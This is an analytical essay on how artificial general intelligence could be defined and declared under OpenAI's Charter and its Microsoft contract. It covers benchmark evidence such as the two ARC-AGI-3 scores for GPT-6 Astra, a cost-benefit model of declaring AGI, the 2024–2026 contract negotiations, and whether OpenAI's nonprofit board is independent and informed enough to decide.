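A system that solves all the tasks scores 100 per cent and counts as AGI. GPT-4 scored 27 per cent and GPT-5, released in 2025, scored 57 per cent. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and reading and writing, but zero for storing long-term memories, because it could not keep learning from its experiences as a person does.

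This gives a decider far more guidance than the Charter does, because it specifies the comparison group, lists the tasks and sets a pass mark. But Hendrycks and colleagues say that they are measuring human-level AI, not "economy-level AI", and that the score does not directly predict automation. They leave out physical skills. The equal weights were chosen to reward breadth and have little to do with what employers pay for. A system that could not process sound would score at most 90 per cent, even if it could do nearly every office job in the country, and a system could score 100 per cent without ever having done a job. The score therefore could not simply replace the Charter's test, and using it would require a different clause.

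ARC Prize, a foundation that runs a series of tests called ARC-AGI, defines AGI as a system that can learn "any skill" that people can, at least as efficiently as they do. The idea comes from the AI researcher François Chollet, who argued that a machine can be good at a task because its makers prepared it for that task, so its intelligence shows only when it meets something new. "Any skill" is a much stricter condition than the Charter's "most" work, and it is unrelated to wages.

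Aguilera Briones tested one claim against several definitions of AGI to see how far they diverge. The claim was that the systems of 2024 and 2025 were AGI because they outperformed a well-educated adult at many cognitive tasks. It held under definitions based on task performance, but not under those based on DeepMind's levels, psychological testing or learning new skills. Under economic definitions, including the Charter's, it could not be settled without evidence on whether the systems could replace workers. The exercise is limited because one person chose the definitions, wrote the claim and did the scoring, and because the evidence predates the models of 2026. Still, Aguilera Briones plausibly concludes that stronger models will not make people agree if they differ about which achievements matter.

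The right definition also depends on what it is for. Aguilera Briones points out that a definition meant to trigger precautions should tolerate false alarms, because a late warning is worse than an early one. A definition that decides a dispute should not tolerate them, because a false alarm can do real harm; under the Microsoft contract, it would have taken valuable rights from a company still entitled to them. The Charter's definition has served as a mission, a contract term and a standard for public claims, and no single degree of strictness suits all three.

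### September 2026: the claims about Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. Brockman told reporters, "For me personally, I do think we're there," according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the ‘AGI Era’ Has Arrived*. He thought people looking back in a few years might pick this model as the first AGI. Fortune reports that his reason was Astra's ability to operate a computer. He added that AGI had come in bits and pieces rather than in the single big moment he had once predicted. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, recorded before the launch, he called AGI "this blurry thing" and said OpenAI's founders had expected a point in time that everyone would recognise. Altman had called it "a very poorly defined term" days earlier, according to Hindustan Times.

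On 6 September Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, wrote on X that AGI had arrived. On the same day, OpenAI's chief scientist called for extreme caution and voluntary slowdowns, according to *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (The Next Web, 2026). Huang had already made one such announcement in March, when he cited the popularity of AI agents such as OpenClaw (TechSpot, 2026). *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang says ‘We’ve achieved AGI.’* (Kahn, 2026) describes his test in March as whether an AI could build a business worth $1 billion. AGI could not have arrived in both March and September unless the test had changed.

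Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of the industry, replied within hours that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions". He also asked whether Huang had a financial incentive to make the claim, Fortune (2026) reports. But critics change their tests too. *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent*, by the consultancy Forrester, points out that Marcus had helped write the October 2025 definition but answered Huang with a different standard, a list of ten tasks from a bet with the policy researcher Miles Brundage. Under the bet, eight successes out of ten would be strong evidence of generality. Forrester thinks several of the ten tasks describe something closer to superintelligence. Marcus is right that a claim needs a definition, but a decider could not let either side choose the definition after seeing the results.

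The AGI Society, an association of researchers in the field, compared Astra with the tests for AGI proposed over the decades. Its *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) concludes that no empirical test is generally accepted, and that neither Brockman nor Huang had specified a definition, test or standard of evidence. It also raises the question of which system is being examined. Around the same time, OpenAI disclosed a proposed solution to a famous problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. An unreleased model had produced the proof, and Astra had helped to formalise and check it. The proof may well be evidence of what OpenAI can build, but it is not evidence that Astra could have found it. A board could perhaps have counted the two models together under the Charter, which refers to "systems", but it would have had more difficulty doing so under the 2019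 contract, which refers to "a system".

### The two ARC-AGI-3 scores

The most widely reported evidence was Astra's result on ARC-AGI-3, the latest of ARC Prize's tests. The test puts a system into simple turn-based games it has never seen, without instructions, so it has to work out the rules and the goal by trial and error. People can solve all the games. Astra scored 62.7 per cent in one set-up and 99.9 per cent in another.

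The two set-ups differ in what the model can carry from one move to the next. In the Standard set-up, which is the same for every company's models, Astra could keep only the notes it chose to write down. In the Provider Adapter set-up, OpenAI's own software also preserved the model's hidden reasoning between moves and compressed long histories so that the model could keep using them. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports scores in the Standard set-up ranging from 17.5 to 62.7 per cent across levels of reasoning effort. With OpenAI's software, Astra scored 96.7 per cent even with reasoning effort switched off, and the 99.9 per cent run was also cheaper, at about $19,000 against $26,000.

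Most headlines used the higher number. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* traces a popular comparison between Astra's 99.9 per cent and the 7.8 per cent scored by OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Sol's score came from the Standard set-up, so the comparison exaggerated the improvement. The like-for-like increase, from 7.8 to 62.7 per cent, was still very large.

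Both set-ups are reasonable. ARC Prize believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games in the Standard set-up, and a common interface is the only fair way to compare companies. The argument for the other set-up is that a person playing the games remembers what she was thinking a moment ago, and a customer who buys Astra gets OpenAI's software with it. If a contract had set a pass mark of 90 per cent without naming the set-up, Astra would have passed in one and failed in the other.

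Astra did show an efficiency that sceptics had doubted. With OpenAI's software and maximum effort, it needed fewer moves than the human baseline on 96 per cent of levels, so it was not winning by trying everything. The baseline was the median number of moves among people who finished a level, in a group of about 500 members of the public whom ARC Prize had not selected for puzzle skill. Before launching the test, ARC Prize had expected such efficiency to keep separating people from machines.

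But the games have fixed rules and definite endings, and most jobs do not. On its launch page, OpenAI quoted Greg Kamradt of the ARC Prize Foundation, who called Astra the best model the foundation had tested. ARC Prize nonetheless wrote of Astra, "we are not claiming that it is AGI", and repeated what it had said when it launched ARC-AGI-3, that a near-perfect score would not be proof of AGI. This is consistent with its definition, since a system could learn every game and still be unable to learn some skill that people can.

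For the Charter's definition, office work is more relevant. Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* sets out OpenAI's own figures:

- **Operating a computer (OSWorld 2.0):** 72.6 per cent, at about 40 minutes a task, against 65.7 per cent and 75 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol.
- **Realistic office tasks (Agents' Last Exam):** 59.3 per cent.
- **Automating workflows with several steps (AutomationBench):** 41.4 per cent.

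Each of these figures is a success rate on tasks that a benchmark's designers chose. The tasks are not weighted by wages and include almost no physical work, so the figures cannot show whether Astra can do just over or just under half of the work in the economy. A 41.4 per cent success rate could even be consistent with outperforming people, if people did worse on the same workflows. Still, the figures make it hard to argue that anyone has shown Astra to outperform people at most economically valuable work, and "highly autonomous" is a strong description of a system that fails more than half of the workflows it is given. A cautious board applying the Charter in September 2026 could reasonably have declined to declare AGI, and would have had better grounds than a board that declared it.

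OpenAI's board, which the company had once named as the judge of AGI, does not appear to have said publicly whether OpenAI had reached it. OpenAI did not claim in its launch materials that it had. Brockman, the company's president, did so for the first time, but he was giving a personal view. By then no payment to Microsoft depended on the answer, so the directors had little reason to give one, and they seem to have left the question to reporters, critics and a chipmaker.

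### Whether AGI is a milestone at all

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think it is a mistake to look for a moment when AGI arrives. They made this argument in their newsletter, AI Snake Oil, after OpenAI's o3 model had prompted an earlier round of claims that AGI was here. The Berkman Klein Center (2025), a Harvard research centre with which both have ties, published a summary in May 2025.

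They compare AGI with the atomic bomb. The Manhattan Project had a real milestone because nobody could doubt whether the bomb had gone off, and because it changed the world at once. In their view, AGI has neither property. New technology affects the economy only as businesses reorganise around it, which took decades with electricity and computers, so a system could cross some threshold without any dramatic immediate effect. They also argue that crossing a threshold would not in itself make a system dangerous, because the danger depends on how much power people give the system as well as on how capable it is.

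They divide definitions of AGI into three kinds and find a fault in each. A definition based on a system's inner workings, such as whether it truly understands, is very hard to test. One based on benchmark scores encourages developers to raise the scores without making anything more useful. The Charter's definition is based on effects in the world, which they think are the right thing to care about, but it does not describe a property of an AI system. For example, whether AI outperforms medical researchers depends partly on whether we let it run large experiments on people. They say we should not, so AI could not do the researcher's job however capable it became. They therefore consider it a category error to ask whether a system in a laboratory outperforms people at their jobs, and think a finding that some system was AGI would make sense only in retrospect.

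Their objection to laboratory tests is strong, and it applies to any decider who would have to rule soon after a new model was finished. But they go too far when they write that a declaration of AGI "is not an actionable event" and would have no implications for businesses. When they wrote this in May 2025, Microsoft could have lost its rights to OpenAI's most advanced technology if AGI had been declared. Companies can attach consequences to any event, including one that scientists think is meaningless. A retrospective finding can also be useful in a contract. If a decider had concluded in 2029 that OpenAI reached AGI in 2027, the companies could have recalculated the payments. A late finding is far less useful when the consequence is a safety measure, because the precautions would have been needed earlier.

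A more general reply is that the law often keeps a vague term and adds a rule for applying it. Legislatures set the age of adulthood at eighteen, and people can plan around it even though no biological fact singles out that birthday. Courts decide whether a driver took reasonable care, or whether a courier is an employee, by weighing a list of factors and following earlier cases. Microsoft and OpenAI could have added a schedule to their contract that did the same. It could have stated, for example, that "most" meant more than half of the wages paid in the United States in 2018, including wages for physical work, and that a system must do the work for a month without help and at least as well as the median person employed to do it. People could have attacked each of those choices as arbitrary, but they would have argued about them before anyone knew whom the answer favoured. Aguilera Briones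 similarly recommends fixing the threshold in advance, recording every change, and applying changes only to later results.

The comparison with law has limits. Courts can give "reasonable care" a fairly settled meaning because they have heard thousands of cases, while a declaration of AGI would happen once, with no earlier cases to follow. An age limit is also hard to game because people can't change when they were born, but a company with billions of dollars at stake can train a model on the tasks the contract lists, or avoid doing so if it would prefer to fail. A precise rule would therefore have shifted much of the dispute from what AGI means to whether the test was honest, and the companies would still have needed someone they both trusted to run it.

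## Who gains from an early, a late or no declaration

The people who could have influenced a declaration of AGI all had an interest in its timing. If OpenAI had declared AGI too early, Microsoft would have lost rights it was still entitled to. If OpenAI had declared it late, or never, Microsoft would have kept selling technology that the AGI clause was meant to withhold from it. Contracts, testimony and public statements document some of the motives on each side. Others are inferred from who would have gained financially, and people can have a motive without acting on it.

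### What each party had at stake

The nonprofit's directors owed their duty to OpenAI's mission, which the clause served. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI considers removing clause blocking Microsoft's access*, the clause was originally meant to keep a potentially powerful technology out of commercial use. A late declaration would have defeated that purpose, while an early one might have driven away Microsoft, which was paying for the research.

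The nonprofit also had money at stake. *Microsoft CEO Testifies in Oakland Trial, Defends Partnership with OpenAI* (Luciano-Adams, 2026) reports the testimony of David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School who appeared for Musk. Schizer said that under the 2023 agreement, OpenAI had to make $275 billion to pay everyone the full amount they were due. The nonprofit's share was $6.08 billion, or about 2 per cent. Its main reward would be any profits after that point, but the investors' entitlements grew by 20 per cent a year from 2025, pushing that reward further away. On paper, the nonprofit therefore had a financial reason to want OpenAI to recover valuable rights soon. But Schizer was criticising how little the nonprofit received, and nothing in his reported testimony suggests that any director thought about AGI in those terms.

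OpenAI's executives and staff stood to gain if the company recovered rights from Microsoft, since many of them had a financial interest in it. But the company also needed enormous sums for computing, and a fight with its largest investor would have made that money harder to raise. Altman told a New York Times conference that OpenAI had not foreseen selling products or raising so much capital, and that with hindsight it "would have picked a different structure", The Decoder reports. He was talking about the whole structure, but the AGI clause was one of the things that made it awkward for investors.

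For Microsoft, an early declaration was the worst outcome and no declaration was the best. Nolan (2025) writes in *As OpenAI restructures, Microsoft locks in long-term gains* that Microsoft reportedly worried that OpenAI would point to one high-performing model and declare AGI prematurely. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, gave a reason for such a worry when he testified in court in May 2026 that Microsoft was "taking a massive dependency on OpenAI" by funding it at the expense of Microsoft's own researchers. He said he wanted to be sure of access to the resulting intellectual property.

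Microsoft also hoped for a large financial return. In January 2023 its president, Brad Smith, sent the board a memo projecting a return of $92 billion on a total investment of $13 billion, about sevenfold, GeekWire reports from the trial. A footnote provided for the 20 per cent yearly increase. Steven Molo, Musk's lawyer, said this would have more than doubled the $92 billion in less than four years. That is right if the increase applied to the whole amount, but the judge's January 2026 order applies it only to the part tied to the 2023 investment, so the total would have grown more slowly. Nadella confirmed the memo's figures but replied that the return could just as easily have been zero.

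The $92 billion is a poor estimate of what a declaration would have cost, because it was a cap on profits and not the value of Microsoft's licence. The licence is hard to value because accounts of it conflict. Molo told the court that the 2023 agreement gave Microsoft access to AGI as well, while OpenAI had said publicly that all its commercial licences excluded AGI. Axios' *Microsoft and OpenAI play high-stakes tug-of-war* (2025) falls between these accounts and describes extremely broad rights until AGI and limited access afterwards. If Microsoft would have kept some access, a declaration was a smaller threat than most headlines suggested.

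OpenAI's other investors had no such licence to lose. They would have benefited from any revenue OpenAI no longer had to share with Microsoft, but by 2025 many were waiting for a restructuring that needed Microsoft's consent. The SoftBank investment then at risk was worth $40 billion, according to *OpenAI completed restructuring, freeing it to go public*. These investors probably preferred a settlement to a declaration, though that is an inference from their position.

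### A simple model of the decision

Suppose that OpenAI cares only about money. Let V be the value of the rights it would recover by declaring AGI, q the chance that the declaration stands after Microsoft challenges it, and C the cost of the dispute, which OpenAI pays whether it wins or loses. OpenAI's expected gain is qV − C, so it profits from declaring AGI if

qV > C.

The break-even chance of success is C divided by V. If V is $40 billion and C is $15 billion, both invented figures, OpenAI should declare AGI when the chance that the declaration will stand is better than 37.5 per cent, whether or not it thinks the declaration is probably right.

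The table applies the model to four cases, again with invented figures.

| Case | V | q | C | Expected result for OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The board decides alone | $40 billion | 0.6 | $15 billion | $9 billion gain |
| Outsiders review the board's decision | $40 billion | 0.2 | $15 billion | $7 billion loss |
| The board decides alone, a year later | $36 billion | 0.8 | $15 billion | $13.8 billion gain |
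| Outsiders review it, and Microsoft keeps most of its rights anyway | $15 billion | 0.2 | $15 billion | $12 billion loss |

Outside review makes an otherwise profitable declaration costly for OpenAI, even though the AI system is the same. This protects Microsoft if the system is not AGI. But if the reviewers are so sceptical that they would also reject most systems that are AGI, OpenAI has no financial reason to declare those either.

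The year's delay in the third row lowers V, because Microsoft's licence has an end date and OpenAI recovers a year less of it. It also raises q, because the system improves and the evidence gets stronger. In this example OpenAI gains more by waiting. A company that followed the model would therefore delay declaring AGI, even if it could get away with it sooner, for as long as the evidence was improving faster than the rights were running out. It would wait longer still if its business was growing quickly enough to raise V.

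In the last row, V is no larger than C, so OpenAI could not profit even if it were certain to win. The October 2025 terms had roughly this effect, because the expert panel made a declaration less likely to stand and Microsoft's longer licence made a declaration less valuable.

### What the model leaves out

C is a single number in the model, but much of it depended on who owned the computers. OpenAI once got all its computing capacity from Microsoft, so if it had declared AGI then, it might have won the dispute but been left without computers to run the system. Axios reports that by June 2025 OpenAI had arranged capacity through Stargate, a data-centre project with Oracle and SoftBank, and had made a deal to use Google's cloud. Each new supplier made a dispute with Microsoft less dangerous for OpenAI. OpenAI needed more computers in any case, so the deals do not show that it was preparing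 to declare AGI.

The damage to OpenAI's reputation would have outlasted the lawsuit. Any later partner would have known that OpenAI's board had voted to cut off its largest investor, and would have asked for better protection or a better price. A declaration that turned out to be wrong would also have made customers doubt the company's other claims.

The model doesn't fit Microsoft perfectly either, because Microsoft also owned part of OpenAI, about 27 per cent after October 2025. If a declaration had moved $40 billion from Microsoft to OpenAI, and OpenAI's value had risen by the same amount, Microsoft's stake would have gained about $10.8 billion, reducing its net loss to about $29 billion.

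The directors' duty is harder to fit into an account of who gains, because it isn't a gain or a loss to OpenAI. Verdict reports that while the companies were discussing the clause, Taylor, who chaired the nonprofit's board, said the directors were "focused on fulfilling our fiduciary obligation" to the mission. A director who took that obligation seriously might have had to vote for a declaration that lost money, or against a profitable one because the evidence was weak. Taylor's statement records a motive, but the chair of a charity could not properly have given any other.

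The largest omission is that a threat can be valuable even if nobody carries it out. *AI Bromance Turns Turbulent*, a 2024 article on the partnership, pointed out that the board's power could give OpenAI leverage in renegotiating the contract. Suppose, in the model, that the dispute would also cost Microsoft $5 billion. If the board decides alone and q is 0.6, Microsoft expects to lose $29 billion ($24 billion in rights and $5 billion in the dispute), while OpenAI expects to gain only $9 billion. Both companies would be better off if Microsoft instead gave OpenAI something worth between $9 billion and $29 billion to drop the clause. OpenAI could receive this without building AGI or claiming to have built it.

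With outside review and a q of 0.2, the threat to declare AGI is much weaker, because OpenAI would lose money by carrying it out. Microsoft would have little reason to pay unless it believed that the directors would declare AGI anyway, out of duty. A board that put the mission first might therefore have been more useful to OpenAI's negotiators than one that put profit first, because Microsoft could not have assumed that the directors would back down to avoid a loss.

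### The negotiations of 2024 and 2025

OpenAI was willing to trade the clause early on. In December 2024 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was discussing removing the clause to unlock future investments, according to Reuters' *OpenAI aims to attract more investment by removing 'AGI' clause with Microsoft* (2024). This reported motive fits the model, in which a company short of capital can get more by selling the power to declare AGI than by using it.

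Six months later, however, Microsoft wanted the clause removed and OpenAI had so far refused, according to a report in The Information summarised in The Decoder's *Microsoft is reportedly barred from building its own AGI until 2030*. Microsoft was withholding its approval of the restructuring as leverage. OpenAI may have changed its mind about the clause or may have been holding out for better terms. The reports rely on unnamed sources and do not establish which.

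AGI was only one subject of the talks. OpenAI wanted to reduce the 20 per cent of its revenue that it paid Microsoft, and Microsoft wanted to keep its intellectual property rights after 2030. They also disagreed about whether Microsoft should get the technology of Windsurf, a coding start-up that OpenAI was reportedly about to buy. OpenAI offered Microsoft a stake of roughly a third in the restructured company if it would give up its claim on future profits. One proposed compromise on the clause would have replaced AGI with artificial superintelligence, a more capable system. This would have postponed the trigger and given Microsoft most of what it wanted for as long as superintelligence had not been achieved.

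Each company could threaten the other. OpenAI considered accusing Microsoft of breaking antitrust law, which the Wall Street Journal reported as OpenAI's "nuclear option". Axios noted that this could have backfired by bringing closer government oversight of OpenAI itself. Microsoft's threat carried less risk, since it only had to stall. A delay would have hurt OpenAI's plans for a share offering, while Microsoft would have kept its existing rights to revenue and future profits.

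Microsoft's power to withhold consent therefore probably gave it more leverage in the talks than OpenAI had from its power to declare AGI. Microsoft already had a working contract, while OpenAI had billions of dollars of investment that depended on meeting a deadline. A declaration in the summer of 2025 might have recovered some rights, but it would have set OpenAI against the company whose approval it needed by the end of the year. The model treats C as the cost of a lawsuit, but a declaration would also have put the restructuring at risk.

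The clause could also have affected what OpenAI published. Wired reported in June 2025 that OpenAI researchers had written an unreleased paper, "Five Levels of General AI Capabilities", which ranked AI systems on a five-step scale. People familiar with the matter told Wired that the Microsoft partnership had come up as a reason not to publish it. OpenAI disputed this and described the document as an early attempt at terminology, not scientific research.

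The paper mattered because anything OpenAI published about levels of ability could have become evidence in a dispute. If OpenAI had said publicly that its models were at a low level, Microsoft could have cited that against a declaration a few months later. If it had named the level that counted as AGI, it would have had less freedom to declare AGI when doing so was convenient. But a public scale could also have helped OpenAI, because a declaration that followed rules published years earlier would have been harder to attack. No one can tell from the reported facts whether OpenAI withheld the paper to protect its bargaining position, and its own explanation is plausible. Still, a company has a reason to keep a word vague when billions of dollars depend on its meaning, and outside researchers can't use the research it doesn't publish.

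Neither company got everything it wanted in October 2025. Microsoft did not get rid of the clause, but it gained the outside panel, two more years of rights and access to models built after AGI. OpenAI got its restructuring and kept the right to make a declaration, though it went on paying the same percentage of revenue. Zeus Kerravala, a technology analyst, told Nolan that Microsoft had traded its role as OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider, which it was struggling to fulfil, for certainty about technology. Microsoft's shares rose 2 per cent on the news.

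The result fits the model reasonably well. OpenAI never carried out the threat, and Microsoft made valuable concessions in a deal that weakened it. But Microsoft would have won concessions through its veto even if the contract had never mentioned AGI, so the outcome cannot show how much the clause alone was worth.

### Nadella's objection

In February 2025, while the contract was still under negotiation, Nadella discussed AGI with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. "Us self-claiming some AGI milestone, that's just nonsensical benchmark hacking to me," he said, according to the transcript Patel published with the episode *Satya Nadella*. His test was whether the world economy was growing at 10 per cent. He argued that if AI was like the Industrial Revolution, it should produce comparable growth, and that most of the winners would be businesses that used AI rather than those that sold it.

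This objection is partly about who decides. A company that chooses the test, runs it and announces the result can always find a benchmark that its product passes. That is a good argument against letting a developer declare AGI alone. It applies equally to Microsoft, as Nadella seems to have acknowledged by saying "us".

Nadella's alternative, a test based on economic growth, also has problems. Growth depends on wars, interest rates and the weather as well as on AI, and even a very capable system would take years to affect it, during which Microsoft would have kept its rights. Nadella was also imprecise about the growth rate, mentioning 10 per cent, 7 per cent and, for developed countries after inflation, 5 per cent. Patel put the world economy at about $100 trillion, so 10 per cent growth would mean roughly $10 trillion of extra output every year. Using that as a contractual trigger would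 have almost ruled out a declaration of AGI.

The terms make Nadella's interest in a demanding test clear, but we can only infer that he chose his test to protect Microsoft's rights. According to The Decoder, The Information presented his remarks, alongside Altman's suggestions that AGI was within sight, as part of the dispute over the clause. In the interview, however, Nadella was answering a question about Microsoft's revenue from AI and did not mention the contract. His argument about self-declaration is sound whatever his motive.

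In a later interview, Patel asked Nadella whether he believed the AI laboratories' forecasts of $100 billion in revenue. *Microsoft's CEO Satya Nadella says he doesn't believe in AGI* quotes his reply that the market had "all kinds of incentives right now, and rightfully so", and treats it as polite scepticism. A company that needed to raise money would have the same incentives to claim AGI.

### After April 2026

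The April 2026 terms removed most of the financial stakes in declaring AGI. OpenAI's remaining payments to Microsoft no longer depend on AGI, and GeekWire, citing The Information, reports that they are capped at $38 billion in total. If the payments are still 20 per cent of all OpenAI's revenue, they will reach that cap after $190 billion of sales. In the model, V has fallen to nearly zero, and OpenAI has no contractual reason to declare AGI at any value of q.

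The immediate reason for the new deal seems to have had little to do with AGI. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal* reports that OpenAI wanted to sell products through Amazon's cloud, which Microsoft feared would break their existing agreement. The October terms had already made the clause much less valuable to both companies, which may be why they could give it up easily.

OpenAI can still gain from claiming AGI, but the money would now come from customers and shareholders. At the launch of GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, Brockman ended his briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era". Franzen (2026), in *'Welcome to the AGI era'*, reports that OpenAI was promoting Astra to businesses as a new way of using computers. The article also attributes to OpenAI the view that Astra probably marks the start of AGI, although the company's launch materials did not make that claim. Brockman's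 personal opinion thus gave OpenAI much of the publicity of a declaration without anyone at the company having to defend it as one.

OpenAI was also preparing to sell shares to the public. By June 2026 it had filed confidentially for an offering, according to CBS News' *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO*, though Semafor reports that it had not decided on the timing. Investors might pay more for a company that they believed had reached AGI first. The filing and Brockman's remark are both documented, but a plan to use the remark to help the offering is not. A comment by Altman is some evidence against such a plan. Formosa Deportiva's *OpenAI hails new era of artificial general intelligence with Astra model release* reports that only days before the launch, he said he had intended to call AGI "an irrelevant marketing term", which would be an odd way to prepare investors for the news.

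A share offering also gives a company reasons to be cautious about claiming AGI. It must tell investors about the risks, and they can sue if it misleads them. When Anthropic filed for its own offering in October 2026, it devoted nearly a third of a 335-page document to risks, including "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. If OpenAI claimed AGI in such a filing, it would have to explain what the term meant and what could go wrong. Its executives can therefore talk more freely about AGI at a product launch, particularly if they present the claim as a personal belief.

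Declaring AGI could also lead to regulation, because a company that announces a system able to outperform people at most work gives legislators a reason to restrict it. In June 2026 Altman himself called for an international body that could coordinate leading AI projects, including by "slowing frontier development when needed". If OpenAI formally declared AGI after that, people would reasonably ask whether the time to slow down had come. So far the regulatory consequences have been small. Brockman's remark that AGI had arrived did not oblige OpenAI to do anything, and Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived*, notes that the US government review Brockman cited was voluntary and that Europe had no check before release.

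Microsoft's interest has partly reversed. It once stood to lose from a declaration, but as a large shareholder with a licence through 2032 it would now gain if talk of AGI raised OpenAI's value. So would other shareholders, including the nonprofit, which gave up its claim on profits above the caps in exchange for shares. *The end of OpenAI's nonprofit era* calls that trade "an enormous loss", while Taylor argued that it offered "a direct path to major resources before AGI arrives". The directors whom OpenAI once named as the judges of AGI now oversee the nonprofit, which benefits when investors believe AGI is near. Its stake was worth close to $200 billion in May 2026, so a 10 per cent rise in OpenAI's value would add nearly $20 billion to what it could spend on its mission.

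## Whether a nonprofit board is able to decide

OpenAI had reasons for naming its nonprofit board as the judge of AGI. The argument for the board has four premises:

1. The directors' duty is to the mission.
2. They are independent of the people who would profit from the decision.
3. They can obtain the technical evidence.
4. Their decision will hold.

The board can decide alone only if all four conditions are true. Even loyal, independent directors can only guess if they never see the models, and a correct decision achieves nothing if the company can force them to withdraw it.

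### Duty to the mission

The claim about duty has the best support. A charity's directors must serve its purpose, as David Schizer, a law professor who testified for Musk, told the jury (The Mendocino Voice, 2026). Public officials can enforce that duty. In Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, the attorney general represents a charity's beneficiaries, which for OpenAI are "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). An engineer whom the two companies hired to test a model would owe the public no comparable duty.

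But a duty to the mission is a reason to seek good outcomes, which can conflict with judging accurately whether a system is AGI. Suppose the directors think a new system falls slightly short of the Charter's definition, but expect Microsoft to sell it recklessly. Their duty gives them a reason to declare AGI anyway. If the system does meet the definition but a declaration would cut off money for safety research, the same duty gives them a reason to keep quiet. A judge would have to ignore both considerations. Directors could not honestly declare something they knew to be false, but with a definition this vague, few findings are plainly false. Their duty therefore better qualifies them to decide what to do with a powerful system than to decide whether it is AGI.

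### Independence from those who profit

In 2023, OpenAI's executives held three of the six seats on the nonprofit's board. Altman is now the only executive among the Foundation's eleven directors. The remaining difficulty is that most of the others also sit on the business's board. OpenAI put seven of the eight directors it had in October 2025 on both boards. In July 2026, the Foundation appointed two more directors to both: David Vélez, founder of the digital bank Nubank, and Robin Vince, head of the financial company BNY. Paul Christiano, who was appointed in September, sits only on the Foundation's board.

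| Directors | Foundation board | Group board |
|---|---|---|
| Bret Taylor (chair of both), Sam Altman, Adam D'Angelo, Sue Desmond-Hellmann, Paul Nakasone, Adebayo Ogunlesi, Nicole Seligman, David Vélez, Robin Vince | Vote | Vote |
| Zico Kolter, Paul Christiano | Vote | Attend without a vote |

Six votes make a majority of the Foundation's board, so Kolter and Christiano would need four of the other nine directors to pass anything, and the nine could always outvote them. If all nine recused themselves because of their duties to the Group, Kolter and Christiano alone would have to decide whether OpenAI had reached AGI.

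OpenAI says that the Foundation and the Group share directors to avoid "fragmented governance" and to make the mission and the business advance together. Sharing them has a practical benefit, since someone who helps run the business will know more about its technology than someone who visits a few times a year. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) questions whether even conscientious directors could keep track of which board they were acting for. It adds that if the shared directors become loyal mainly to the Group, the Foundation's power to dismiss the Group's directors will mean nothing, because they would have to use it against themselves.

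Some directors also have outside interests. The *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review from October 2026, points to a $20 billion contract with the chipmaker Cerebras, in which Altman and D'Angelo own shares. It also notes that Taylor runs Sierra, one of OpenAI's business partners. The review calls this pattern self-dealing. Shares in a supplier would give a director a reason to avoid any decision that might interrupt OpenAI's spending, though no obvious reason to declare AGI early or late. A fight with Microsoft could have interrupted that spending. OpenAI describes D'Angelo and Taylor as independent. Under the terms OpenAI agreed with California, the Group's own board decides whether a Group director's outside relationships could compromise his judgement.

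The premise is therefore only partly true. Most directors do not work for OpenAI, but nearly all are formally responsible for its commercial success.

### What directors could find out

A controlling board should have better access to evidence than any outsider, because it can ask to see unreleased models and question the people who built them. OpenAI has strengthened this right since 2023. In a memorandum signed with the California Attorney General (2025), it promised the Foundation access to the Group's research, models and staff that the Foundation reasonably needs for its mission. If the Foundation and the Group disagree about what the Foundation needs, the Foundation's board decides.

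Former directors describe a very different experience. Helen Toner testified that she learned of ChatGPT's launch in November 2022 from screenshots on Twitter, Lopatto (2026) reports in The Verge. She was not surprised because she was used to the board being poorly informed, and she concluded that Altman "was not motivated to help the board perform the oversight role". Daily Journal reports that she described a wider pattern of secrecy and resistance to oversight. Tasha McCauley testified that the nonprofit's structure depended on managers keeping the board informed, and that the directors "had real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us".

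Shivon Zilis, another former director, said the board had "voiced extreme concern" that ChatGPT was released without any communication with directors, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust*. She works for one of Musk's companies and is the mother of four of his children, so she had a reason to favour his side. Toner and McCauley had lost a fight with Altman. But their accounts, all given under oath, agree on the main point.

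Managers might have treated a system they thought was AGI quite differently from ChatGPT. OpenAI launched ChatGPT as a research preview, using a model closely related to ones it already sold, and few people there expected it to become so popular. Still, a board that learned about ChatGPT from social media could not have counted on hearing about a research result that nobody had announced.

GPT-4 Turbo, a model from 2023, is a closer comparison because the dispute was about a fact. Musk's lawyer contended that Altman had released it without a safety review and had falsely told colleagues that it did not need one. Schizer assumed for the sake of argument that this was true, and said no board should tolerate such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe. The directors had heard about the matter from Sutskever, who included it in a 52-page memo about Altman in 2023. Sutskever testified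 in an October 2025 deposition that most or all of the memo's screenshots came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. He had believed her without speaking to the company lawyer whose opinion was at issue, and he still did not know whether the model had gone through the review. He said he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge for matters like this".

The independent directors had asked for the memo because they wanted evidence. Although Sutskever was the company's chief scientist and sat on the board with them, they still had only a second-hand account of what had happened to one model. He had suggested several people they might question but did not know whether anyone had done so. To declare AGI, the directors would have needed to know what a model could do across most of the economy, which is much harder to establish than whether a review took place.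 Better reporting would not have removed this difficulty. Toner told the court that making AI models is "more like alchemy than chemistry" and that there is no clear-cut way to test whether they are safe.

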